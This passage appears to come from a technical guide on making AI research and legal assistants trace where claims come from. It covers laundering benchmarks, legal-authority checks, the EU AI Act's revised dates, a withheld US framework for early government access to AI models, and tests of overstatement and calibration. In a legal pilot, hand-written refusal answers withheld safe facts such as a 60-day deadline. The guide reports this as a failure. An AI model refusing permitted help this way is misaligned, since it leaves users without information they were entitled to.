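Like Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini identified origins and then failed to use them. Jiao and colleagues gave it increasing amounts of help on 30 scenarios. With a full map of the citations, it still laundered 22 of them. With a list of the pages at the start of each chain, it laundered 6. It stopped laundering only when the prompt stated the conclusion, such as what type of source the claim rested on. Asking it to reason step by step, without mentioning sources, helped little.

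The gap matters most in systems where one model reads the pages and another writes the answer. The researchers had a model read each scenario, write a short briefing, and choose a label for the evidence from a fixed list:

- independent primary sources
- a single unverified origin
- circular reporting
- unknown

The same model then answered the question without seeing the pages again. It received either the briefing alone or the briefing and the label. In a third version, Claude Opus supplied both the briefing and the label.

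| Model | Labelled correctly | Laundered, briefing only | Laundered, own label attached | Laundered, Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak cases, but its prose briefings usually omitted that judgement, and 76 of the final answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label cut that number to 3. With Opus's label, none of the four models presented a weak claim as established, and each accepted all 96 controls.

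A label written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field, because in both cases no model rewrote the judgement on the way. Telling Opus to explain the evidence in prose also stopped the laundering, but the four models then accepted only 344 of the 384 controls. The prose sometimes added doubts, which the answering models repeated.

Labels strongly affect how models present weak claims, so labelling errors carry over into their answers. When GPT-4.1-mini labelled the 100 weak claims, it wrongly marked 41 as independently sourced. The four answering models presented those claims as established in 159 of 164 answers. They presented correctly labelled weak claims as established in none of 236 answers.

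A builder should therefore test the labelling model on both weak and well-sourced claims. Of the 20 models that Jiao and colleagues tested, nine labelled every case correctly, including the inexpensive GPT-5 mini. Mistral-7B also caught all 100 weak claims, but it recognised only 1 of the 96 well-sourced controls, so an assistant that relied on it would doubt nearly every claim.

The list of labels doesn't cover the most common situation in law, where everyone repeats one genuine primary source. Jiao and colleagues added a count of independent sources to the record they released. A policy assistant should also pass on the source class, so that the answering model doesn't treat a claim based on one statute like a claim based on one rumour. Each test contained a single claim, and nobody has shown that the labels stay with the right sentences in a report with dozens of claims.

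### Finding copies when links are missing

Every LaunderBench page lists its citations, but many live pages don't. Dates, wording and mistakes can help trace some of the missing sources. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava explain why shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the right answer but seldom on the same wrong one.

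Suppose two websites each get 20 per cent of their answers wrong, and each question has 100 possible wrong answers. If they work independently, the chance that both give the same wrong answer is 0.2² ÷ 100, or 0.0004. If one of them copies 80 per cent of its answers from the other, the chance is about 0.16, about 400 times higher. The chance that both give the right answer rises much less, from 0.64 to 0.77.

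Dong and colleagues tried the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops. For 100 books whose authors they had checked against the cover, choosing the most common list was right 71 per cent of the time. Discounting probable copies raised this to 83 per cent, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for near-identical lists raised it to 89 per cent. *Data Fusion* (2015), a later version of the work, also describes how to tell which site copied the other. A site whose accuracy on the shared items differs greatly from its overall accuracy is probably the copier.

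The method needs many shared answers, and five articles about a leak have only a few details in common. Even so, an odd mistake that appears in several of them, such as the same wrong bill number, strongly suggests copying. A repealed deadline is weaker evidence because two writers may each have used an old copy of the legal code, and Dong and colleagues point out that out-of-date values are more common than other errors. Copying can also be indirect. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) distinguishes co-copying, where several sources copy from one, from transitive copying, where a source copies from another copier.

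Real cases can be even harder. Jiao and colleagues collected ten cases in which a false or unsupported claim first appeared as an unsourced edit to Wikipedia. Other publications repeated the claim, and in six cases the Wikipedia article later cited those publications as evidence. GPT-4o-mini classified the claim as established in seven of the ten cases. Adding the original edit to the pages given to the model did not change that number, because the model treated the edit as another supporting source.

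For live pages, an assistant could follow this procedure, which draws on these findings but which nobody has tested as a whole:

1. Take one claim at a time, since a reporter may have witnessed one fact and borrowed the next. For each article, save the link or words that give the basis for that claim.
2. Follow each citation back to a document, a person with direct knowledge, or a page that gives no basis, and open it. In a pilot by Jiao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini laundered 2 of 30 claims when it saw the origin's caveat and 23 when it saw only confident repeats.
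3. Compare publication dates, using archived copies if the pages have changed. An article can't have taken a claim from one that came out later.
4. Compare wording and mistakes. Shared quotations from a public document prove little, because two reporters can copy the same statute separately.
5. Group the articles that share an origin, and count the groups.
6. Mark two origins as independent only if there is evidence of separate access, such as each reporter's own interview. Otherwise record their independence as unknown.

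When the assistant doesn't know whether several sources are independent, it shouldn't write that they confirm the claim or that they all copied one another. It should count them as one source when deciding how confident to be. This will sometimes undervalue good reporting, but the arithmetic above shows how much worse the opposite mistake can be.

The number of origins depends on the claim, as reports on the AI safety bill that Politico published in October 2026 show. Reuters credited Politico, so their two reports count as one origin for the claim that Anthropic was circulating a draft. Anthony Cimino's statement on Anthropic's behalf is a second origin for the claim that the company wrote it. Three accounts of the draft's danger threshold conflict, and they don't show which writers had read the draft. The record for the threshold claim should say "independence unknown", and the assistant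 should read the draft instead of counting how many accounts agree.

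## Checking legal force, jurisdiction and date

An assistant can quote an official text accurately and still give a wrong answer, because the rule may not cover the user's situation. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The assistant answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day deadline for civil cases. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a US agency is a party.

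Suppose the court entered its judgment on 1 May 2026. The wrong answer would do little harm to a person who asked that week and filed early. But someone who asked on 10 June would think the deadline had passed, and might give up an appeal they could still file until 30 June.

The sentence that sets the 30-day deadline in the cited paragraph makes exceptions for three other provisions, according to the Fourth Circuit's copy of the current text, *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026). One is the 60-day paragraph, and another, Rule 4(a)(4), could also matter here. If a party files certain motions on time, such as a request for a new trial, the period starts only when the court has dealt with the last of them. An assistant that followed every cross-reference before citing a passage would find both exceptions.

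### Claim, authority and context

Taranukhin and Shwartz call their framework CLAW, for Claim-Law Authority Warrant. It treats warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court or agency, the date, the stage of the case and the type of user. An authority warrants a claim if it meets five conditions:

- It exists.
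- It supports the claim.
- It applies in this context.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

If the user had sued a private company, the same answer with the same citation would meet all five. A program that compares only the sentence with the passage can't tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in context.

The check covers claims that could plausibly change what the user does, such as a filing deadline. A general remark that deadlines vary usually doesn't qualify.

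The framework covers eight types of failure, and one answer can contain several. The examples below are illustrative, though the last two and the one about *Casey* come from the paper.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source or quotation doesn't exist | An invented case about late appeals |
| Attribution | A real source doesn't support the claim | Rule 4 cited for the maximum length of a brief |
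| Authority status | The answer overstates the source's legal force | A dissent presented as the court's ruling |
| Jurisdiction | The rule belongs to another court or legal system | A state's appeal deadline given for a federal case |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete, suspended or not yet in effect | The *Casey* test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court has overruled |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case | Counting from the judgment while a motion for a new trial is pending |
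| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a mistake in the question | Explaining why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case, when she joined the majority |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although authority or facts are missing | A 30-day deadline for a tenant whose location is unknown |

A reviewer also gives each claim one of seven support labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
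|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim and its conditions are met | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for a 60-day deadline in the Veterans Affairs case |
| Inferential support | The claim follows through a definition, exception or cross-reference | SB 53's definition of "frontier developer", for a named company's duty to report |
| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), for a 30-day deadline in the Veterans Affairs case |
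| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for the claim that every civil appeal is due in 30 days |
| No address | The source covers the topic but not the claim | The Cal OES page, for SB 53's 15-day deadline |
| Out of scope | The source doesn't apply in this place, time, court or situation | A California trial order, cited as controlling in British Columbia |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none decides the question | Courts that disagree about a new statute |

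Some of these labels overlap. Taranukhin and Shwartz label the 30-day answer "partial support", but a reviewer could reasonably call it "out of scope" because the 30-day rule doesn't govern the case. The choice matters because an assistant can fix a partly supported claim by narrowing it, but has to find another authority if the source is out of scope.

The framework scores the choice of response separately. An assistant may answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise or abstain, and a good response often combines several of these. An assistant that states an unsupported deadline as settled law scores zero on this measure, however helpful the rest of its answer is.

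Serious errors also count for more in a weighted error rate:

Weighted error = total weight of unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims ÷ total weight of all claims

Suppose an answer contains three correct background claims, each weighted 1, and a wrong deadline weighted 5. Its unweighted error rate is 25 per cent, but its weighted rate is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. These weights are invented. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that legally trained reviewers help set the real weights before testing begins.

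### The pilot

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six questions. Two were about appeals, one against the Department of Veterans Affairs and one against a private company. The other four were about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent, the *Casey* test, a missed deadline in a bankruptcy appeal, and how long a tenant has to bring a claim over broken heating.

They wrote three answers to each question by hand. The first stated a default rule or accepted the question's premise, the second refused or gave a generic disclaimer, and the third gave only what the authority supported. They extracted 42 claim-authority pairs from the 18 answers. The table counts the labels they gave to whole answers.

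| Answer | Real, relevant source | Claims warranted | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

All 18 answers would pass a check that their sources were real and relevant, but only seven were suitable. The one successful default answer was about the private company. The refusals contained no false legal claims, but they left out information the assistant could safely have given, such as the 60-day deadline.

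The researchers designed the answers to produce this pattern and used no AI system. The pilot therefore shows that reviewers can separate the labels, but not how often real systems fail. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge this and say their case would be weaker if the new measures rarely changed the results of existing tests. They propose a next round of 20 to 50 questions with answers from several public systems. A first full benchmark of 250 questions would take roughly 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

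Some evidence suggests that the later conditions are harder to test than the first. In *Legal Hallucination*, part of the study of eight ChatGPT models described earlier, the best checking agent reliably found non-existent cases but struggled to detect misquotations and misrepresented content.

### From proposal to repeal

To check a regulation's date and status, the assistant should answer these questions in order. Has the text been adopted? Is it in force? Does the particular provision apply yet? Has a later act amended it? Has a court or agency stayed (suspended) it, or has a later act repealed it? The order matters because an unadopted text can't be in force, and a text in force may contain duties that don't yet bind anyone.

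The EU AI Act is a good test because lawmakers changed its timetable shortly before a major deadline. The Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the original law, the requirements would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027.

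*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, replaced both dates. Article 1(40) sets 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment came into force six days before the first of the old deadlines.

| Status | Evidence to look for | High-risk rules in the AI Act | The 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
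| Proposed | A document marked as a proposal | 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Adopted | Final votes and signatures | Signed 13 June 2024 | Parliament voted 16 June, Council decided 29 June, signed 8 July 2026 |
| In force | Publication date and entry-into-force article | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Applicable | Application date for the particular provision | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 27 July 2026, with later dates for some provisions |
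| Amended | A later act that changes the text | 27 July 2026 | No later change identified |
| Stayed or repealed | A court or agency order, or a repealing act | No stay or repeal identified | No stay or repeal identified |

The last two rows should carry the date of the search, since finding no later change is weaker evidence than finding one.

Each stage also produced documents that an assistant could mistake for the law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the high-risk rules after the Commission decided that standards and other support were available, or on a final date if that took too long. The enacted text has fixed dates instead. An assistant that relied on the proposal might tell a company to wait for a decision that the law doesn't require.

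Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. In June, the website SAIG described changes "introduced by" that agreement, although the amendment wasn't yet law. The Council's copies show their status more clearly. A June version of the Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has no adoption date. The Council's 8 July version includes the adoption date, but the regulation's number is blank because the Official Journal had not yet published the regulation.

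### How older sources mislead

Many accurate descriptions of the AI Act became misleading on 27 July 2026, when an amendment took effect. KAN, a German workplace safety body, had correctly reported in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) that the Act would apply from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, gives the same date in *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024) after describing the requirements for high-risk systems. Its page still had that wording on the day the amendment took effect.

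The agency's sentence remains true as a general statement because the amendment changed the exceptions to the Act's general application date, not the date itself. The sentence therefore supports the claim that "the Act applies from August 2026", but not the claim that the high-risk rules apply from then. A checker that looks only for the date in the cited page would approve both claims.

Copies of the law can mislead in the same way. Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, on a compliance company's website, reproduces the original article on dates, so an assistant could quote it word for word and still give the wrong dates. The unofficial page *Article 113* is more useful because it identifies the amending regulation and includes a warning that the page's wording differs from the 2024 text.

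In late July 2026, EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, listed the 2024 publication as "In force". That label describes the Act as a whole, so some dates in the original wording may no longer be current.

The consolidated text is the easiest version to read, but EUR-Lex's *Consolidation* states that consolidated texts have no legal effect. The Publications Office of the EU's *Legal notice* states that, since July 2013, only legislation in the electronic Official Journal counts as authentic. When an amendment changes a date, an assistant should therefore cite the amending act.

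Even the authentic amendment contains a misleading date. Its first recital, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the Act's rules will apply, but Article 1(40) delays some of them until August 2028. The recital closely matches one in the Commission's proposal and seems to be left over from it. An assistant should take application dates from the articles, because the recitals give background and reasons.

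Commentary is often useful for finding such changes. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) has a 2025 reference number, but its author updated it on 21 October 2026, and it correctly states that the Act will take full effect in 2028. A filter that used only the original year would discard it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* helps readers avoid concluding that the EU delayed the whole Act. Duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose AI models, continued, and most transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026.

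The amendment also has transitional rules. If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the new application date, the requirements generally cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The assistant should therefore answer "2 December 2027" when a company asks about a new Annex III system, but if the system already exists, it should explain the transitional rules or ask when the system went on the market.

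For the new system, the provenance record should cite Article 113(c)(i) as amended by Regulation 2026/1744. It should record that the text is in force, that the duty isn't yet applicable, and when the assistant last checked for changes.

### Where the check needs a lawyer

A date in an official journal is fairly easy to verify, but other claims depend on how courts read a provision. Even the 60-day appeal period has been difficult to apply. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit considered whether this longer period applied when the government was a party elsewhere in the litigation but not to the appeal. The court first dismissed the appeal as late. According to Justia's *United States v. Conner* (2018), it then withdrew the dismissal after finding that its earlier decision in *United States v. Brumfield* was inconsistent with its other cases.

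*United States v. Ronald Conner* explains that the Supreme Court had settled a related disagreement between appeals courts but had left this question open. The Fifth Circuit judges concluded that changes to the rule and the underlying statute in 2011 had superseded *Brumfield*, from 1999. Congress had tried to clarify when the 60 days apply in the *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011*, but the judges were still working out the consequences seven years later.

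Before that decision, an assistant would have found a rule that seemed to allow 60 days to file and a precedent that seemed to allow only 30. Choosing whichever looked more authoritative would have hidden the conflict. The assistant should have labelled the claim "unsettled", shown both sources and told the user to ask a lawyer. It could also have pointed out that filing within 30 days would meet either deadline.

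The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee's *Report to Standing Committee* describes concerns about this kind of risk. A litigant suing a federal employee might rely on the longer appeal period, and a court might later decide that the employee's conduct had no connection with federal duties, which would make the appeal late. The committee added two safe harbours, including one for cases where the United States represents the employee.

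The pilot included a question about a bankruptcy appeal. The rule sets a deadline, but its text doesn't settle whether missing it deprives the court of the power to hear the case. That depends on the governing statute and on decisions in the relevant circuit. Commercial legal databases track whether later courts have followed or rejected a decision. An assistant without access to one should tell the user that it couldn't check this.

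In the EU, a company might ask whether retraining its model counts as a "significant change" in design and so ends the exemption for existing systems. The assistant can quote the amended article and the recital that explains the exemption, but neither gives a test for every case. The high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so courts have not had to apply them to a company. An assistant could help a lawyer collect the arguments on each side. Taranukhin and Shwartz would count such an argument as warranted if the assistant states the current law accurately, labels the argument as an argument and discloses any authority against it.

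## Wording claims that rest only on commentary

An assistant sometimes has to answer before it has found the official text, and some official texts aren't public. Its answer can still be useful if the assistant makes clear what it read.

### When to flag a claim

A flag is a short phrase telling the reader that a claim is commentary-only. The assistant should add one when all of these conditions hold:

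- The claim is about what an official document contains or does.
- The assistant hasn't opened the passage that would settle it.
- A mistake could change what the reader does or concludes.

When a claim rests only on commentary, the assistant should note this in the sentence that makes the claim. A general warning at the end of a report, such as "some sources may be secondary", leaves the reader to guess which claims it covers.

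The table shows four wordings for claims about SB 53, California's AI incident law. The last example is invented.

| What the assistant has read | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The official text | The text provides | "Section 22757.13 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident." |
| An official explanation | The agency says | "According to an Assembly committee analysis, developers have 15 days from the incident." |
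| A news story or client note | An outlet reports, and the text was not found | "CalMatters reports a 15-day deadline. I did not find the text of the law." |
| An argument about meaning or effect | Analysts argue | "One law firm argues that a near miss counts as an incident." |

The committee analysis is wrong about when the 15 days begin. The second wording doesn't correct the mistake, but a careful reader can see from it where to check.

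If the assistant knows why it doesn't have the primary source's text, it should give the reason. Readers can stop looking if "the agency has not published the rule", but they may want to try again if "the PDF did not load". The choice of verb also matters, because "confirms", "notes" and "points out" all imply that a claim is true, while "reports" leaves that open.

The assistant does not need to flag an interpretation it has attributed to its author, because "the firm argues" is accurate whether or not the firm is right. It also does not need to flag a statement about the commentary itself, such as what a newspaper told its readers. But an attributed sentence can still assume something about the law. "The firm argues that the 15-day deadline is too short" treats the deadline as a fact, so the assistant still needs to check or flag the deadline.

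### The order on early access to AI models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals partly with government access to advanced AI models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) told readers that the government would get access up to 30 days before companies release the models "more broadly". An assistant that had read only short news accounts like this one might write:

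> The June 2026 executive order requires AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before public release, creating a licensing system.

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contradicts most of that sentence. Section 3(b) tells officials to "design a voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" provide access. Thirty days is the maximum. The framework applies only to "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency's director designates with the help of a classified test of cyber capabilities.

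The 30 days also end on a different date, when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which are organisations that get it early. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in a client note that this would give the government access earlier than a rule tied to public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. The government's access could begin on 2 August, but a reader of the bad sentence would expect it to begin on 1 September.

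Commentary can be right on one point and wrong on the next. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, another client note, correctly ties the 30 days to trusted partners, but then states that the order "explicitly bars" the government from making the scheme a mandatory licensing requirement. Section 3(c) is weaker, providing only that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" such a requirement. This leaves open whether officials could use some other power to the same effect.

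Fenwick also reports that an earlier proposal had a 90-day review period. The signed order contains no drafting history, so an assistant can't check this against the text and should write "Fenwick reports".

### What the government has withheld

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 4 August Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that the White House didn't plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

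The nonprofit Protect Democracy had by then sued for the records. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the government had handed over 132 pages, but that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

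Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports on a letter of 30 October in which the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found for a narrowed version of the request. An index to the records lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cites national security among its grounds for withholding it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

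An assistant can write from these reports that the framework exists and that the government has refused to release it. "The government has released nothing" would be wrong, because it released 132 pages. The letter and index are the primary sources for the refusal, so an assistant that has read only Bot Mutiny's account should credit Bot Mutiny. The Information's story relies on the same letter, so it doesn't independently confirm what the letter says.

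None of this shows what the framework requires. Axios wrote in August that the framework was "expected to" cover matters such as confidentiality and cybersecurity, but these also appear in the order, so the expectation may come from the order.

Protect Democracy also writes that the administration set up the process without "legal authority of any kind", which is one side's position in a lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny, the government identified a draft executive order from May as its record on legal authority, and withheld that as well. The assistant should attribute the claim to Protect Democracy and mention the lawsuit.

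### Is the result a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) gives two pieces of evidence for this view. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, because of security fears. OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

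If that account is accurate, the government can stop or narrow a release even though the order calls the framework voluntary. Section 3(c) doesn't refute the argument, because the argument is about how officials behave, not what the section authorises. But two interventions don't show that every developer needs approval before release, as a licensing system would normally require. The framework might settle that question, but it is unpublished, so "analysts argue" is the right wording for now.

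The assistant should name at least one of those analysts and shouldn't imply that everyone objects to the order for the same reason. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents the order as continuing the administration's reliance on broad executive discretion. The two events also need their own sources, because "Conner argues" attributes only the conclusion, not the facts it rests on.

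A repaired version of the bad sentence might read:

> Executive Order 14409 directs officials to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. According to Bot Mutiny's account of an October letter, the government has refused to release the framework, so I could not check its terms. Adam Conner argues in Lawfare that the result is licensing in practice.

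When space is short, the assistant can cut detail and keep the distinctions:

> A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to advanced AI models. The scheme's terms aren't public, and some analysts call it licensing in practice.

### Claims stronger than their source

The bad sentence also overstates its claim, which can happen even when the assistant has opened the right document. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ForceBench to test whether AI judges notice this kind of overstatement. They call the problem "citation laundering", but they don't use the term to mean several reports sharing one origin.

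Each test item has one fixed passage and two claims about it, one that the passage supports and one that is slightly too strong. For instance, a passage says men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the overstated claim is that they were. Two research assistants independently reviewed every item. The main results use 198 pairs, which cover five kinds of overstatement. The examples here apply those five kinds to the access framework.

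| Kind | Supported claim | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Developers can give the government access | Developers must give the government access |
| Modality | The framework is expected to cover confidentiality | The framework covers confidentiality |
| Scope | The framework is for covered frontier models | The framework is for all new AI models |
| Time | The framework was unpublished in September 2026 | The framework will stay unpublished |
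| Number | Access lasts up to 30 days | Access lasts 30 days |

Four models acted as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. With an ordinary prompt, a judge labelled each claim as fully supported (1 point), partially supported (0.5) or not supported (0). It failed a pair if the overstated claim scored at least as high as the supported one:

Violation rate = pairs where the overstated claim scores the same or higher ÷ all pairs

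The judges failed 374 of 792 pairs (47.2 per cent). When the prompt asked whether the passage warranted wording of that strength, they failed 194 (24.5 per cent).

A tie or an answer that the software can't read counts as a failure, so the judges didn't necessarily prefer the overstated claim in 47.2 per cent of pairs. They may often have given both claims full marks. A tie at full marks is still a problem for someone building an assistant, because the scores wouldn't prompt the software to send the overstated sentence back for revision.

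The improvement didn't depend on listing the five kinds of overstatement. A prompt that asked about strength without naming them also produced a rate of 24.5 per cent, while one that listed irrelevant criteria produced 50.9 per cent. A builder can get most of the benefit by asking one direct question about strength.

A simple program that looked for lost qualifiers, such as "may" becoming "will", failed 23.2 per cent of pairs, slightly fewer than the models did. Wang and colleagues had designed it around the kinds of change in the test, so it would probably miss subtler ones. It could still run alongside a model with little extra computing.

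ForceBench selects passages where overstatement was easy to construct, so it doesn't measure how often assistants overstate their sources. It also leaves out the authority of the source, so a judge could score perfectly and still approve "the order requires access" if the cited news story contained that exact claim. An assistant therefore needs a separate check that its wording matches the source class in the provenance record. Software could reject "the order provides" whenever the record shows that the assistant never opened the order.

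### Conclusions that smooth over the evidence

A research report usually draws each conclusion from many documents, and the assistant may leave out whatever complicates the story. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. Their method, SmoothScore, has four main steps:

1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report.
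2. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for support, and another looks for limits, exceptions and contrary evidence.
3. The software groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together.
4. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means material overstatement, and 4 or more means severe overstatement.

The researchers tested seven systems on questions from four benchmarks. Luna and Sol are OpenAI models, Opus and Sonnet are Anthropic's, and DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents. The ranges show the lowest and highest rates across the four benchmarks.

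| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Luna 5.6 with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Sol 5.6 with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

At least 22 per cent of claims were materially overstated in every test, but the exact rates depend on a rather subjective judgement. Two people scored 73 claims and gave the same score to 58 per cent of them. Of the claims that the judge model scored 3 or higher, one of the two people agreed on only 62 per cent. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the rates, and the large difference between Gemini and Sol is hard to explain by judging errors alone.

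The benchmarks cover general research questions, not law, but the same patterns are familiar from policy work. In one pattern, an agent combines several supported facts into a conclusion that none of the sources tested. An assistant would do this if it concluded from the order and the two interventions that "the United States now licenses AI models." Questions that ask for a choice between options also seemed to encourage smoothing. A user who asks "Is the framework voluntary or is it licensing?" may push the assistant to pick one, when the accurate answer is that the order calls the framework voluntary and the framework's terms are secret.

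The systems cited many documents without opening them. On one benchmark, Luna opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19 per cent), and Sonnet opened 34 of 1,458 (2 per cent). They worked mostly from search extracts, and Luna's had a median length of 585 characters. An extract of that size could include the 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 and leave out section 3(c).

Singha Roy and colleagues then tried two remedies on both models. They gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, with web search turned off, and they added instructions to keep claims calibrated to the evidence. The table shows the share of claims that were still materially overstated.

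| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to be careful helped most when it could read the evidence. Reports based on full documents were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. A builder should both make the assistant open each source before writing and tell it to keep the limits the source puts on its claims.

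Searching for contrary evidence can also improve a finished draft. When Luna and Sonnet revised their reports using the evidence that SmoothScore had collected, their scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points respectively, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without new material. The revised reports were two to three times as long, which may account for some of the gain. The marking scheme also measured general quality, not smoothing.

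### How many flags are too many?

Flagging a claim as based only on commentary can mislead readers as well as inform them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large US experiment by Li and Aral, found that links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong. Highlighting the system's uncertainty made people trust the results less, whether the stated confidence was high or low. A flag could therefore lower trust even in a well-reported claim.

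How an assistant words its doubt also affects readers. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave people answers to medical questions from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more of the questions right. This gives some support for writing "I did not find the text of the law" rather than an impersonal disclaimer.

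Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. Similarly, if an assistant flags only half of its commentary-only claims, readers may assume that it checked the others. The assistant therefore has to apply the rule to every claim that meets its conditions, which is another reason to keep those conditions narrow.

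None of these experiments tested a flag about a missing official text. Warnings that name a specific weakness seem to help language models, since an editor's note about a single unsupported source nearly eliminated laundering in LaunderBench. People may react differently.

Too many flags would make a report tiring to read and the important ones easy to miss. When a whole paragraph rests on one article, a single flag at the start is enough. The source class of a harmless background claim can stay in the provenance record, where readers can look it up. A builder could test the flags by giving people a report and asking which claims they would check before acting. The flags need rewording if people can't pick out the commentary-only claims, and there are probably too many flags if people want to check everything.

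## Stating calibrated confidence about legal facts

When a claim rests only on commentary, an assistant can flag it and add a percentage to show how likely the claim is to be wrong. The percentage is worth including only if it is well calibrated, and the only way to check calibration is to mark a large set of the assistant's claims right or wrong.

### Three measures of confidence

In the formulas below, p is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the assistant states for a claim, and y is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong.

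Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy in groups. Software sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

An ECE of 0.10 means that stated confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average.

The Brier score works claim by claim, and lower is better:

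Brier score = average of (p − y)² over all claims

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that an honest forecaster gets the best expected score. If a claim has a true chance t of being right and the assistant states p, the expected score is (p − t)² + t(1 − t), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals t.

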